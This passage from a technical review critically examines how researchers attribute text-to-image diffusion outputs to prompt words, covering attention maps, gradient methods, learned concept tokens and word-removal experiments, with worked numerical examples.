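The advantage comes both from using attention outputs and from letting the concept vectors attend to the image. Taking the maps from attention weights instead of outputs lowered the first score from 71.0 to 59.9, and preventing the concept vectors from attending to the image lowered it to 34.9. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) found a similar advantage in FLUX.1-dev. Small networks trained to outline objects from the model's internal features reached an IoU of 63.8% with concept maps as an extra input, compared with 58.3% with averaged attention maps.

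Later methods try to sharpen the outlines further. *Seg4Diff* found that words and image regions match most closely in particular layers, especially layer 9 of the model it examined. *AnchorDiff* (2026) uses a concept's attention only to pick a starting point, then spreads out from there by following the attention between image positions.

However, a concept map does not measure contribution. Nothing in the image attends to the concept vector, so removing the vector does not change the image, even if its map is bright. The benchmark photographs were not generated from prompts, so there were no prompt words that could have contributed to them. The map for "dog" shows where a dog is, even if "dog" was not in the prompt and another word caused the dog to appear.

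The softmax also runs over the concepts the user lists, so the scores at each position sum to 1 across that list. Suppose a position on a dog has a dot product of 2 with "dog", 1.5 with "cat" and 1 with "grass". With only "dog" and "grass" on the list, "dog" gets 0.73. If the user lists "cat" and "grass" instead, "cat" gets 0.62 and the dog appears on the map as a cat. In the benchmarks, Helbling and colleagues always listed the correct class.

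### Why attention looks additive

Attention maps would be easier to defend as attributions if each token simply added its own piece to the image. Within one layer this holds if the weights stay fixed, because taking out token i then removes only its own term w_i u_i, the weight times the value vector. With several heads there is still one term per token, because the layer combines the heads by multiplying with a matrix. For a single head, the size of the change is

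$$\|o - o^{(-i)}\| = w_i \,\|u_i\|$$

where o is the output with all tokens and o⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the output without token i. *ETC* (2026), a paper on shortening the image input of vision-language models, uses this identity to justify attention weights as a measure of relevance. It adds the caveat that the identity gives no exact causal attribution once the model recomputes its attention.

An invented example, with single numbers for the value vectors, shows how much depends on that caveat:

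| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hat" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| "monkey" | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| other tokens | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Output | | | 0.50 |

A heat map would show a larger weight for "hat" than for "monkey" at this position, 0.5 against 0.3. But "monkey" adds six times as much to the output, because the value for "hat" is so small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020), which did not study image models, found such cases in the language model BERT. BERT's separator tokens receive very large weights but have short value vectors, so they add little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens. It was only −0.06 for ordinary words, so a large weight on an ordinary word did not usually go with a short vector.

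If we delete "hat", the softmax increases the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output rises from 0.50 to 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.80. With the weights held fixed, the output would have fallen to 0.40.

Even if the attention weights stayed fixed, the tokens' contributions to the finished image would not add up, because the later layers are non-linear. Suppose the next layer outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 0.45. With all tokens present, the input is 0.50 and the output is 0.05. Removing "hat" lowers the input to 0.40, and removing "monkey" lowers it to −0.10, so either removal alone reduces the output to zero. The two losses sum to 0.10, twice the original output.

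Tang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion can produce different images from the same attention maps. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed the adjective while forcing the model to reuse the first prompt's attention weights. With "metallic" the shed turned gray, and with "wooden" it turned wooden. Because the weights were identical by design, no heat map could show this difference, which must have entered through the value vectors. Tang and colleagues attribute the effect to adjectives that attend too broadly, and the map for "rusty" does spread across the image. But CLIP also lets the adjective influence the vectors of all later words, so the vector for "shed" may itself have carried information about the wood.

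Summing a map over all positions to get one score per word is even less reliable. For the prompt "A man is cooking, Minecraft Style.", *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026) reports that this sum ranks padding tokens above "man", "cooking" and "Minecraft". High attention to a token does not necessarily mean that the image's content depends on it. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) found that suppressing the most-attended token at each step in Stable Diffusion 3 did not reduce how well the images matched their prompts.

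### Content words and style words

Heat maps can still be used to compare where in an image the model attends to two words. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) uses DAAM to examine whether SDXL separates what a painting shows from how it is painted. It combines 80 everyday objects with 50 styles (23 artists and 27 movements) in four phrasings, such as "a cow with Rembrandt style", for a total of 16,000 prompts.

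For each image they made masks for the content word and the style word and computed the IoU of the two. Some overlap is normal for any two words, so they subtracted the result from a baseline:

$$\Delta = \text{mIoU}_B - \text{IoU}_{CS}$$

The baseline mIoU_B is the average overlap over all pairs that combine the content or style word with one of the remaining words. In the cow prompt, these pairs include "cow" with "a" and "Rembrandt" with "style". A positive Δ means that the content and style words overlap less with each other than these pairs do. On average, their overlap was lower by 0.64 standard deviations.

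Δ varied widely around the average. It was 0.43 for "giraffe" and 0.39 for "banana", but 0.04 for "bed" and 0.03 for "person". Among the artists, Dürer had the highest value at 0.35, and Rembrandt was the only one below zero, at −0.07. An artist's name evidently affects the subject matter of an image as well as its style. In the cow picture, the model seems to have applied Rembrandt's style by dressing the cow, and part of the style map lies on its clothes. The image of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, also showed a woman beside the carrot.

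Some of Ferrara and colleagues' explanations are less convincing. They say that figurative movements separate content from style better than abstract ones, but Baroque has the lowest value of all the movements (0.07) and Minimalism one of the highest (0.35). They also suggest that a Rembrandt picture of a "person" has a rare positive Δ because his many self-portraits make "Rembrandt" attend to faces, but that should increase the overlap with "person", not reduce it.

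The baseline makes separation easier to find because it includes words such as "a" and "of". Tang and colleagues found that attention to articles is spread broadly across the image, so their masks tend to overlap with those of other words. A style word can also affect parts of the image outside its attention map. In "a Rembrandt painting of a cow", "Rembrandt" comes before "cow", so the text encoder can write the style into the vector for "cow". The cow could then look like a Rembrandt even if the map for "Rembrandt" covers only the background.

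### Competition step by step

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) directly measures how much each word's score depends on the other words in the prompt. The method recomputes one token's attribution with different sets of the other tokens present, then averages each other token's effect on it over the possible orders of adding them. In the example above, "hat" would have a weight of 1 if it were the only token. Adding "monkey" lowers this by 0.29 on average and adding the other tokens lowers it by 0.21, which leaves the observed 0.5. The method works for any attribution score, including ConceptAttention's. But it explains only the score, so if the score misstates a word's effect on the image, the breakdown does too.

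Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, follow the competition over time. They ran 60 prompts with 16 seeds each through Stable Diffusion 1.5, and kept a separate DAAM map for each of the 30 steps instead of one total. Entropy measures how spread out a map is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where p_i is position i's share of the map's total. An even map over 4,096 positions has an entropy of 8.3, and one spread evenly over 400 of them has 6.0. For two words with maps A and B, their interface shows the smaller of the two values at each position, min(A, B), and the difference A − B. If the values at one position are 0.6 for "apple" and 0.3 for "table", the shared part is 0.3 and "apple" leads by 0.3.

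In "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map for "apple" covers the fruit, while the map for "table" spreads over the surface beneath it. The maps for a color word and its object often overlap, and when a prompt names two objects, each can have the stronger map in different parts of the image. The maps change most between early steps and then settle. The interface divides each run into four phases, but Xiao and Legrady chose that number for consistency and do not claim that the model has four stages. They also warn against reading the maps as proof of causation.

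The timing supports their warning. The maps are most stable in the late steps, but Yi and colleagues found in the same model that the words influence the picture least in those steps. DAAM adds up all steps with equal weight, so much of a word's final map can come from steps in which deleting the word would make almost no difference to the picture.

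## Gradients and learned directions in embedding space

A gradient measures how much the picture would change if a token's vector were slightly different, which attention weights do not show. Let f be a measurement on the image, such as a detector's score, and let c_i be the vector of token i. The gradient of f with respect to c_i gives the rate at which f changes as c_i moves in any direction.

A gradient can miss a large contribution if the effect has saturated. Suppose the vector for "bed" moves in a straight line from a padding vector to its normal value, and the chance of a bed in the image rises steadily to 0.90 by the halfway point, then stays there. At the normal value, a small change in the vector makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. Someone who reads the gradient as a contribution will conclude that "bed" does nothing, even though the word is the only reason the image contains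 a bed.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and two colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. If c stands for all the token vectors of the prompt and c′ for their baseline values, token i gets the score

$$\text{IG}_i = (c_i - c'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{c_i} f\big(c' + \alpha(c-c')\big)\,d\alpha$$

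All the vectors move together, and α is the fraction of the path they have covered. For "bed", the slope is 1.8 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.90, the word's full effect. The scores of all tokens sum to f(c) − f(c′), so the method is complete in the sense defined earlier.

The method can satisfy completeness and still hide an interaction. If f = xy and both inputs go from 0 to 1, neither input has any effect alone, because f stays at 0 if either input does. Along the straight path x = y = α, the gradient with respect to x is y, which equals α and averages 1/2. The same holds for y, so each input gets a score of 1/2. The function x/2 + y/2 would give the same two scores, although its inputs don't interact. The plain gradient at the end of the path is 1 for each input, which adds up to twice the actual change.

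The scores also depend on the path. For xy, if x moves from 0 to 1 before y does, x gets a score of 0 and y gets 1. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives to the straight line, including paths that adapt to the model and paths that a generative model defines. Even on the straight line, the result depends on inputs that correspond to no prompt. The functions xy and x²y agree whenever each input is either 0 or 1, so no experiment that adds or deletes whole words could distinguish them. Yet integrated gradients gives x a score of 1/2 for xy and 2/3 for x²y. With token vectors, most of the path runs through mixtures of a word and its baseline that the model was never trained on.

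The path can run through the text encoder's input or its output, and the difference is similar to that between deleting a word and masking its vector. In the small T5 models that stored a spatial relation in the second shape's vector, a path through the output should give most of the attribution for the relation to the second shape's word.

Integrated Hessians reports the interaction separately by applying integrated gradients twice, first to f and then to each resulting score. For two different inputs, the pair term is

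$$\text{IH}_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The Hessian is the matrix H from the earlier Taylor expansion. For f = xy the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is 1/4. The pair occurs in both orders, (x, y) and (y, x), so it gets 1/2 in total. For x/2 + y/2 the pair gets 0, so the method distinguishes the two functions.

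However, the interaction in xy is 1, and Integrated Hessians assigns only half of it to the pair. It assigns 1/4 to each input, although neither has any effect alone. The method can also miss interactions that come from a sharp bend in a function. In the earlier attention example, the layer that outputs only the excess over 0.45 has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the bend.

### Tracing a changed word through Stable Diffusion

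In principle, f can be any smooth measurement on the finished image, but its gradient then has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation and can make the gradient unstable. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, avoid this by predicting properties of the image before denoising finishes. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At step 6 of 28, it correctly answered 67% of questions about details that the prompt had left open. A vision-language model given the image decoded at the same step correctly answered 44%.

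Yamamoto and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door, and generate both images from the same starting noise. The measurement f is the log-probability that the language model gives to the answer "red" minus the log-probability it gives to "blue". They then move the noisy latent and the text input in a straight line from the blue run to the red run, averaging the gradient of f over 32 points. A component's score is this average multiplied by the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs.

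The scores are for 1,375 internal components, mostly attention heads, rather than for the words of the prompt. They show where in the network a changed word takes effect. Because the baseline is another color, they measure the effect of "red" compared with "blue", not with no color at all.

To check the scores, Yamamoto and colleagues ran one prompt of a pair but replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other run, at every step. The swap succeeded if a separate model judged that the finished image showed the other prompt's attribute. The table gives success rates for five attributes, with 16 pairs each:

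| How the components were chosen | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Scores from the decoded picture | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Scores from the activations | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

Swapping about 2% of the components was thus usually enough to change the attribute. The evidence is good because the judge was given only the finished image and did not use the language model that produced the scores. It is less clear how many components are specific to one attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues also tried to introduce an attribute, such as a blue door, by training small adjustments to only eight components. This worked in 34% of images with the eight highest-scoring components for that attribute, 17% with the top eight for a different attribute, and 8% with eight random ones. Some components, such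 as the feed-forward layer in the first block, scored high for every attribute.

The component scores need not sum to the total effect. If one component passes its whole effect on to another, which then determines the answer, both get full credit, and their scores sum to twice the effect. The scores are therefore better for ranking components than for measuring each one's share of the effect.

The share of the score that passes through text tokens decreases from step 6 to step 21. This agrees with Yi and colleagues' finding that removing the prompt late in the process changes little. All these results come from one model, and no human raters checked the judge.

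### Tokens that suppress a target

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, score the prompt tokens at each denoising step. Their model generates text, not images. It starts with hidden positions after the prompt and fills them in over 64 steps.

Aswal and Hudelot run one layer of the network twice, with the prompt present and with it masked, while keeping the text generated so far the same. They then integrate the gradient of F_t along the line between the two sets of activations, where F_t is the log-probability of a target answer at step t. By default, the target is the words the model has filled in so far. Each token gets a score, which is positive if its activation raises the probability of the target and negative if it lowers it. An attention map has no negative values, so it cannot show that a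 token lowers the probability.

In Aswal and Hudelot's main example, the model has to decide whether "channel" has the same sense in two sentences, and it correctly answers yes. The word "France", from the phrase "between France and England", has a negative score in the shallowest layers, where it lowers the probability of a yes. By the middle layers its score is positive. So even the sign of a token's contribution can depend on the layer at which one measures it. Aswal and Hudelot picked this example by hand for its clarity.

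The scores sum to the change in F_t that the prompt causes only if the sum includes the positions of the generated text. At a deeper layer, those positions already contain information from the prompt, so their scores include part of the prompt's effect. Similarly, in an image model with joint attention, some of a word's effect would appear in the scores of the image positions.

A computer approximates the integral using a finite number of points. With the 12 points used for the main analyses, their rule would give each input of f = xy a score of 0.54 instead of 0.50, making the total 8% too high. In a separate check with 1,000 points, the scores added up to within 0.8% of the correct total.

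Another test used puzzles that require several linked facts. The scores concentrated on the relevant facts to nearly the same degree whether the model answered correctly or not, which suggests that the errors arose from how it used the facts. Aswal and Hudelot describe such results as hypotheses to test in later intervention experiments. They have tested only one small model, with 355 million parameters.

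They expect the method to carry over to other diffusion processes. An image version would compare the model with and without the prompt on the same latent. It would therefore miss the effects of earlier steps, just like the single-step differences of composable diffusion.

### A concept as a weighted sum of words

The methods so far assign credit to words or components that are already there. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, instead ask which other words could produce the same images as a given concept. Their method, Conceptor, learns an artificial token

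$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

where each w_i is the vector of a real token in the text encoder's vocabulary, before the encoder has processed it. For a concept such as "painter", Chefer and colleagues generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and added noise to them. They then trained a small network to choose the weights α_i so that, with the artificial token in the prompt, the model predicts this noise as well as possible.

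The reconstructions are close to the originals. Across 188 concepts, the FID between the images from the artificial tokens and the original images was 9.8, compared with 7.1 between two sets of original images and 18.2 for the best competing method.

To explain a single image, Chefer and colleagues remove one token from the sum and regenerate the image with the same seed. If the new image is nearly identical to the original by CLIP similarity, they leave the token out. They repeat this until removing any remaining token would noticeably change the image. This left "twisted" and "gecko" for a picture of a snake, and "pepper" and "fingers" for one of sweet peppers, where "fingers" supplied the shape.

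The result for "painter" is relevant to crediting artists. Of 100 images, 67 kept the name of at least one famous artist, although the prompt named none. Removing these names either changed the painting in the picture completely or made it disappear. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a painter relies on famous artistic styles.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. It removes "Monet" from an artificial token that contains it, but the ordinary prompt doesn't contain "Monet". The vocabulary also has far more tokens than a vector has dimensions, so many different sums can give the same vector. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the training with new images, about 80% of the ten highest-weighted tokens recurred for concrete concepts and 72% for abstract ones. Across all fifty tokens, only 58% recurred for concrete concepts and 51% for abstract ones.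 The highest-weighted words are therefore fairly stable, but low weights are not very informative.

Removing tokens one after another also makes the result depend on the order of removal. If "Monet" and "Renoir" could each supply the style alone, the procedure would drop whichever it tested first and keep the other. An artist's absence from the final list is therefore weak evidence that the name had no effect.

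### Directions within one token's vector

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) look for the range of effects that one token can have. They generate 10,000 images from a prompt such as "A picture of a dog" and pick pairs of them. They add noise to the first image of a pair and let the model estimate the clean version. They then compute f, the squared difference between this estimate and the second image. The gradient of f with respect to the vector for "dog", taken at the text encoder's output, shows how to change the vector to move the estimate towards the second image.

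Each gradient mixes several changes, so Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 of them and separate the directions they have in common. They do this in two ways. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the gradients vary most. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, learns a list of directions and represents each gradient as a combination of a few of them. Adding one of the resulting directions to the vector for "dog" might change the breed or the coat.

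The first test of the method used a small model trained on simple shapes, where the attributes that could vary were known. The method found the correct number of directions for squares (three) and triangles (four), but eight instead of six for circles. Moving the vector along the two extra directions changed the image six to nine times as much as moving it in random directions. This showed that the extra directions were real and that the network had learned to respond to changes that meant nothing in its training data.

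For large models based on SDXL, nobody knows the correct answer, so Skierś and colleagues compared the directions they discovered with random ones of the same length. The random directions changed the images by 0.07 to 0.10 on a perceptual distance scale, and the discovered ones by 0.22 to 0.29. Principal component analysis kept 65 to 95 of 2,048 directions, depending on the concept. Most changes to a token's vector thus have little effect, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

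These directions show how changing the vector for "dog" could affect an image, but they don't measure how much "dog" contributed to a particular picture. Changing one token's vector can also change other subjects in the image. Skierś and colleagues show this happening when they shift a vector strongly in prompts with several subjects, and attribute it to the context that each token's vector carries.

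### Why a linear sum of vectors is not additive in the image

Conceptor's formula looks like the additive decomposition that the value function lacked. But what adds up are the vectors. If S is the set of tokens kept in the sum, the value function is

$$v(S) = m\Big(G\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i w_i,\; s\Big)\Big)$$

Everything outside the inner sum is non-linear, from the text encoder to the decoder, and the measurement m usually is too. The weights α_i therefore do not measure how much each token changes the image.

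Text encoders are non-linear even before the first attention layer, because they rescale vectors to a standard size before each attention layer. Suppose one token contributes (3, 0) to the sum and another contributes (0, 4). Rescaled to length 1, the first alone becomes (1, 0). The sum of the two, (3, 4), has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding the second token has reduced the first one's contribution from 1 to 0.6, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

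Chefer and colleagues give an example of how much a token's effect can depend on the tokens it is combined with. The token "link" is part of the sum for "bridge". Used alone, it produces Link, the video game character. In the sum, it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture, so no fixed contribution for "link" could describe both effects.

ELROND's directions add up approximately for small changes, as the Taylor expansion predicts, but small changes are of little use for steering. Skierś and colleagues usually combined three directions at a strength of 40, and in their test on "monster" the variety of the images grew only slowly below a strength of 10.

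They also moved the text input in a straight line between pairs of concepts, such as "Person" and "Old person", and tracked the generated images in CLIP's space. Over 700 such paths, the distance from start to end was only 17% of the distance traveled. The figures fit jitter better than the strong curvature they infer, because the average cosine between one step and the next was −0.47, and points scattered at random would give about −0.5. The result still shows that equal steps in the text vectors need not produce equal steps in a measurement on the images, but CLIP's space is another model's measure of similarity, so we can't tell from it how curved the path would look to a person.

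## Removing or replacing one word and generating again

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can change one word, generate again and compare the images. This works even with closed services that return only finished images, whereas computing noise predictions, attention maps or gradients requires access to the network itself.

The experimenter picks R seeds. For each seed s, the model generates one image from the full prompt p and one from a version p_i without word i. The experimenter applies the measurement m to both images and averages the differences:

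$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{s=1}^{R}\Big[m\big(G(p,s)\big) - m\big(G(p_i,s)\big)\Big]$$

Comparing images generated with and without a word gives an estimate of that word's leave-one-out effect. Using the same seeds for both prompts removes some of the random variation, because two images that start from the same noise often share a layout. Testing every word in a prompt of n words takes n + 1 images per seed, one for the full prompt and one for each removed word.

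### What to put in the word's place

Besides breaking the grammar, deleting a word can make the measurement impossible. "A respected doctor at the hospital" becomes "a respected at the hospital", which no longer mentions a person. If the new images contain no people, a classifier that labels people as men or women has nothing to label.

Neutral words avoid both problems, but they are often less neutral than they look. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compares four of them in two closed models. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in over 60% of the images for "a human being", "a person" and "an individual", but mostly women for "someone". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women for all four. Suppose GPT Image 1.5 draws nearly all nurses as women. An auditor measuring how much "nurse" shifts the gender of the people pictured would then find a much larger shift from "a person" than from "someone".

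A language model can also choose the replacement. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2023) used BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in sentences. BERT's replacements for "doctor" included "physician", "surgeon" and "official". Averaging over many such words makes the result depend less on any one of them. But BERT picks words that suit the context, and these often have the same effect as the original. If the image model draws surgeons as men as often as it does doctors, replacing "doctor" with "surgeon" makes it look as if "doctor" has no effect on gender.

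A replacement can also bring in the attribute under study. One of BERT's proposals for "respected" was "female".

In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make each change and adjust the rest of the prompt to fit. When it replaces the man in a prompt about "a man and his son", it also changes "his" to "her". The new prompt reads naturally but differs in two words, so the comparison measures the contribution of a concept rather than a single word.

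### What to compare

A perceptual distance compares the features that a vision network extracts from the two images, so it reacts less to small shifts than pixel distance does. Both distances need a baseline, because even a trivial edit to a prompt, such as an added comma, can change the image. One option is to measure the distance that such an edit causes and count only what exceeds it.

Measuring only how far the image moves can also make words seem to interact when their effects on the image are additive. Suppose deleting one word moves the image 3 units in feature space, deleting another moves it 4 units in a perpendicular direction, and the two moves add as vectors. Deleting both words then moves the image 5 units, not 7. If the two moves were equal and opposite, deleting both words would leave the image where it was.

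Image-text similarity can go up or down, so it shows whether the image fits "a hat" better or worse without the word. The text must stay the same for both images, or the score changes even when the picture doesn't. A vision-language model can answer a more specific question, such as whether the monkey is wearing a hat. Its answer is the easiest to interpret, but it misses any change the question doesn't cover, and these models make mistakes.

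### Which word makes the doctor a man

Lin and colleagues wanted to know which word in a prompt causes Stable Diffusion 1.4 to underrepresent women. They had BERT replace a word, generated one image for each new prompt, and used CLIP to classify the person as male or female. If P_S is the share of images that show a given group after BERT has replaced the words in S, word i in a prompt of k words gets the score

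$$\text{TI}_i = \sum_{\substack{S \not\ni i \\ |S| \le r-1}} \frac{P_S - P_{S \cup \{i\}}}{\binom{k-1}{|S|}}$$

With r = 1, the only possible S is the empty set, and the score is the leave-one-out effect with replacement instead of deletion. With r = 2, the formula adds the word's average effect when BERT has already replaced one other word. These are the results for "a respected doctor at the hospital" with r = 1, where a positive score means that the word makes men more likely:

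| Replaced word | Images showing a woman | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.0% | |
| "doctor" | 53.3% | +0.373 |
| "respected" | 26.7% | +0.107 |
| "at" | 20.0% | +0.040 |
| "the" | 20.0% | +0.040 |
| "a" | 13.3% | −0.027 |
| "hospital" | 0.0% | −0.160 |

"Doctor" clearly matters most, but the other scores are less certain. All the percentages for replaced words are multiples of 1/15, which suggests 15 images per word. If so, the score for "respected" amounts to fewer than two images. If one of the 15 came from the prompt "a female doctor at the hospital" and showed a woman, leaving it out would halve the score. Even if replacing "hospital" had no effect, 15 images would contain no women about 7% of the time, so the slight female bias that Lin and colleagues infer for that word could be due to chance.

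The classifier adds further uncertainty. Lin and colleagues compared CLIP with another classifier, DeepFace, on 140 people cropped from the generated images and concluded that the two were consistent, but the reported precision and recall imply that CLIP labeled about 33 of these people female and DeepFace only 13. This difference of 14 percentage points is larger than the score for "respected", although some of the error cancels out when CLIP judges the images from both prompts.

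A larger test used 150 prompts of the form "a confident doctor at the mall", combining six adjectives, five occupations and five places. On average, "doctor", "scientist", "confident" and "rational" made men more likely, while "nurse", "caring", "sensitive" and "salon" made women more likely. These averages are better evidence than the single prompt because each word appears in 25 or 30 prompts, but they hide any interactions between words. For example, "caring" might change the images of doctors but not those of nurses, who may already be nearly all women.

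### Where changing one word at a time fails

Replacing one word at a time (r = 1) in "the ceo of a fortune 500 company" gave every word a score of zero, because the original prompt and every altered version produced only images of men. Replacing up to two words at once (r = 2) gave several words nonzero scores, with the largest for "ceo" and "company". This is a negative interaction like the one between "bed" and "mattress". Testing all pairs as well as single words in a seven-word prompt takes 29 versions of the prompt instead of 8, and it still misses cases where any one of three words is enough to produce the same result.

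Positive interactions have the opposite effect, because each word gets credit for the whole interaction. In terms of the dividends θ_B, the leave-one-out effect of a word is the sum of the dividends of all the sets that contain it. Adding up the effects of all the words gives

$$\sum_{i} \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big] = \sum_{B \neq \varnothing} |B|\,\theta_B$$

The true total effect includes each dividend once, but the sum of the effects of removing each word includes the dividend of a pair, such as "baseball" and "bat", twice and that of a triple three times.

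A word's effect can also be positive on one measure and negative on another. *PrompTHis* (Guo, Shao and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that shows artists how their edits to a prompt changed the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding "in monet style" to "a pig in the sky" gave impressionist pictures, one of which had no pig. In that case, removing "monet" would bring the pig back. The name would score positive on a measure of impressionism and negative on a pig detector, while a perceptual distance would show only that the image changed. This is a single image, so it does not show how often an artist's name displaces the subject.

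PrompTHis also has to divide credit when two prompts differ in several words. It gives the changed words weights that sum to 1, no matter how little the image changed. A word gets more weight if adding or removing it often accompanies the same kind of change in the images. In one example, adding "white" changed the color of a vase, while adding "besides a computer" had no obvious effect. But if an artist always adds two words together, we cannot tell from their edit history which one matters, or whether both are needed.

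Guo and colleagues tested eleven participants, who identified the words behind the difference between two groups of images with 97% accuracy. Their accuracy was only 78% when they were asked to summarize what given words did across a session. Some reported a word's most obvious effect and missed that it had a different effect in another context.

Some papers call the result of removing one word a Shapley value, so it helps to check the formula. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing whether a platform really runs the image model it advertises, introduces the Shapley value of a token as the change in CLIP similarity "when a specific token is removed". But its formula averages that change over subsets of the other tokens, and it doesn't specify the weights that a Shapley value requires for subsets of different sizes.

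The formula also compares each image with its own shortened prompt. If removing "hat" from "monkey with hat walking" gives a monkey without a hat, the new image may fit the shorter prompt as well as the original image fits the full one. "Hat" would then get a score near zero for this removal, even though the hat has disappeared.

### Deleting many words at once

Another approach is to delete random groups of words and fit a simple model to the results. Dehghani's (2025) master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, applies this approach to models that edit a picture according to an instruction. The picture stays the same while the instruction varies, so "Transform the weather to make it snowing" becomes "to make snowing" in one version and "weather to" in another.

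For version j, z_ij is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not. D_j is the distance between the new image and the one from the full instruction, computed from features of the vision network DINOv2. The method chooses the coefficients θ that minimize

$$\sum_j w_j\Big(D_j - \theta_0 - \sum_i \theta_i z_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad w_j = e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2}$$

where δ_j measures how far the meaning of the shortened instruction is from the original. The coefficients serve as the importance of each word. For this instruction, "snowing" had by far the strongest influence.

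The weighted R², the share of the variation in distance that the linear model explains, was 0.72 for InstructPix2Pix, 0.62 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.13 for Diffusers-Inpaint, with 64 shortened instructions each. The first two values changed with the number of instructions:

| Shortened instructions | InstructPix2Pix | Img2Img-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 128 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
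| 256 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The mean squared error for InstructPix2Pix fell from 0.018 to 0.008, so its R² declined because the distances varied less, not because the predictions became less accurate. There are also only 128 ways to keep or delete seven words, so a set of 256 must contain repeats.

How additive the words appear depends on the distance measure as well as the model. With 30 shortened instructions, R² for InstructPix2Pix was 0.76 when Dehghani used cosine distance for both texts and images, and 0.95 with Wasserstein distance for both.

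To test stability, the thesis added "###" to the end of ten instructions and checked whether the same words remained important. The overlap between the sets of important words was 0.85 for all three models, where 1 means identical sets. The linear model explained only 13% of the variation for Diffusers-Inpaint, so an explanation can be stable and still describe the model badly. A separate accuracy test compared the coefficients with keywords chosen in advance. This measures whether the coefficients match human expectations, but not whether they predict the images.

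A linear fit leaves all interactions in the error term, together with random variation between images, so an R² of 0.72 doesn't show that the interactions are small. An equally weighted additive fit to the invented values for "bed" and "mattress" has an R² of 0.74, even though the interaction is −0.78. The same kind of fit for "baseball" and "bat" has an R² of 0.90. Generating several images from each shortened instruction would help separate interactions from random variation.

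The kernel width σ also affects what the coefficients mean. With a large σ, all shortened prompts count about equally, so each coefficient is close to the word's average effect across them. With a small σ, the fit depends mostly on prompts close to the original, so the coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects. In a fit to detection rates instead of distances, shrinking σ would lower the coefficient of "bed" from 0.51 to 0.12 and that of "mattress" from 0.41 to 0.02.

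Dehghani acknowledges that deleting words can break the grammar or distort the meaning, and that a linear model may be too simple for diffusion models. Most of the detailed fit results also come from an instruction in which one word dominates, which favors an additive model.

### Closed models

Kalibhat and colleagues tested two closed image models, GPT-Image and Imagen 4. A language model proposed adding, removing or replacing concepts to make the images fit their prompts less well, and an automatic judge decided whether each edit had succeeded. GPT-Image did worse when an edit removed an important relation or action. Imagen 4 did worse when the prompt contained unrelated or conflicting details about the setting. These results don't give the average effect of any one word, because they are patterns across many prompts and the language model chose edits that were likely to cause failures.

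There seems to be no published word-removal study of the closed models that came later in 2026, such as GPT-Image-2.5. Many services don't let users set the seed, so an experimenter has to compare averages over unpaired images. Hidden prompt rewriting is a bigger problem, since a rewriter might put a deleted hat back or change the rest of the scene. On the *GenOlympiad* (2026) benchmark, the strict score of GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. At least one service lets users turn rewriting off. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) disabled prompt expansion in Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro through its official interface, and a removal experiment could do the same.

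## Shapley values and interaction indices

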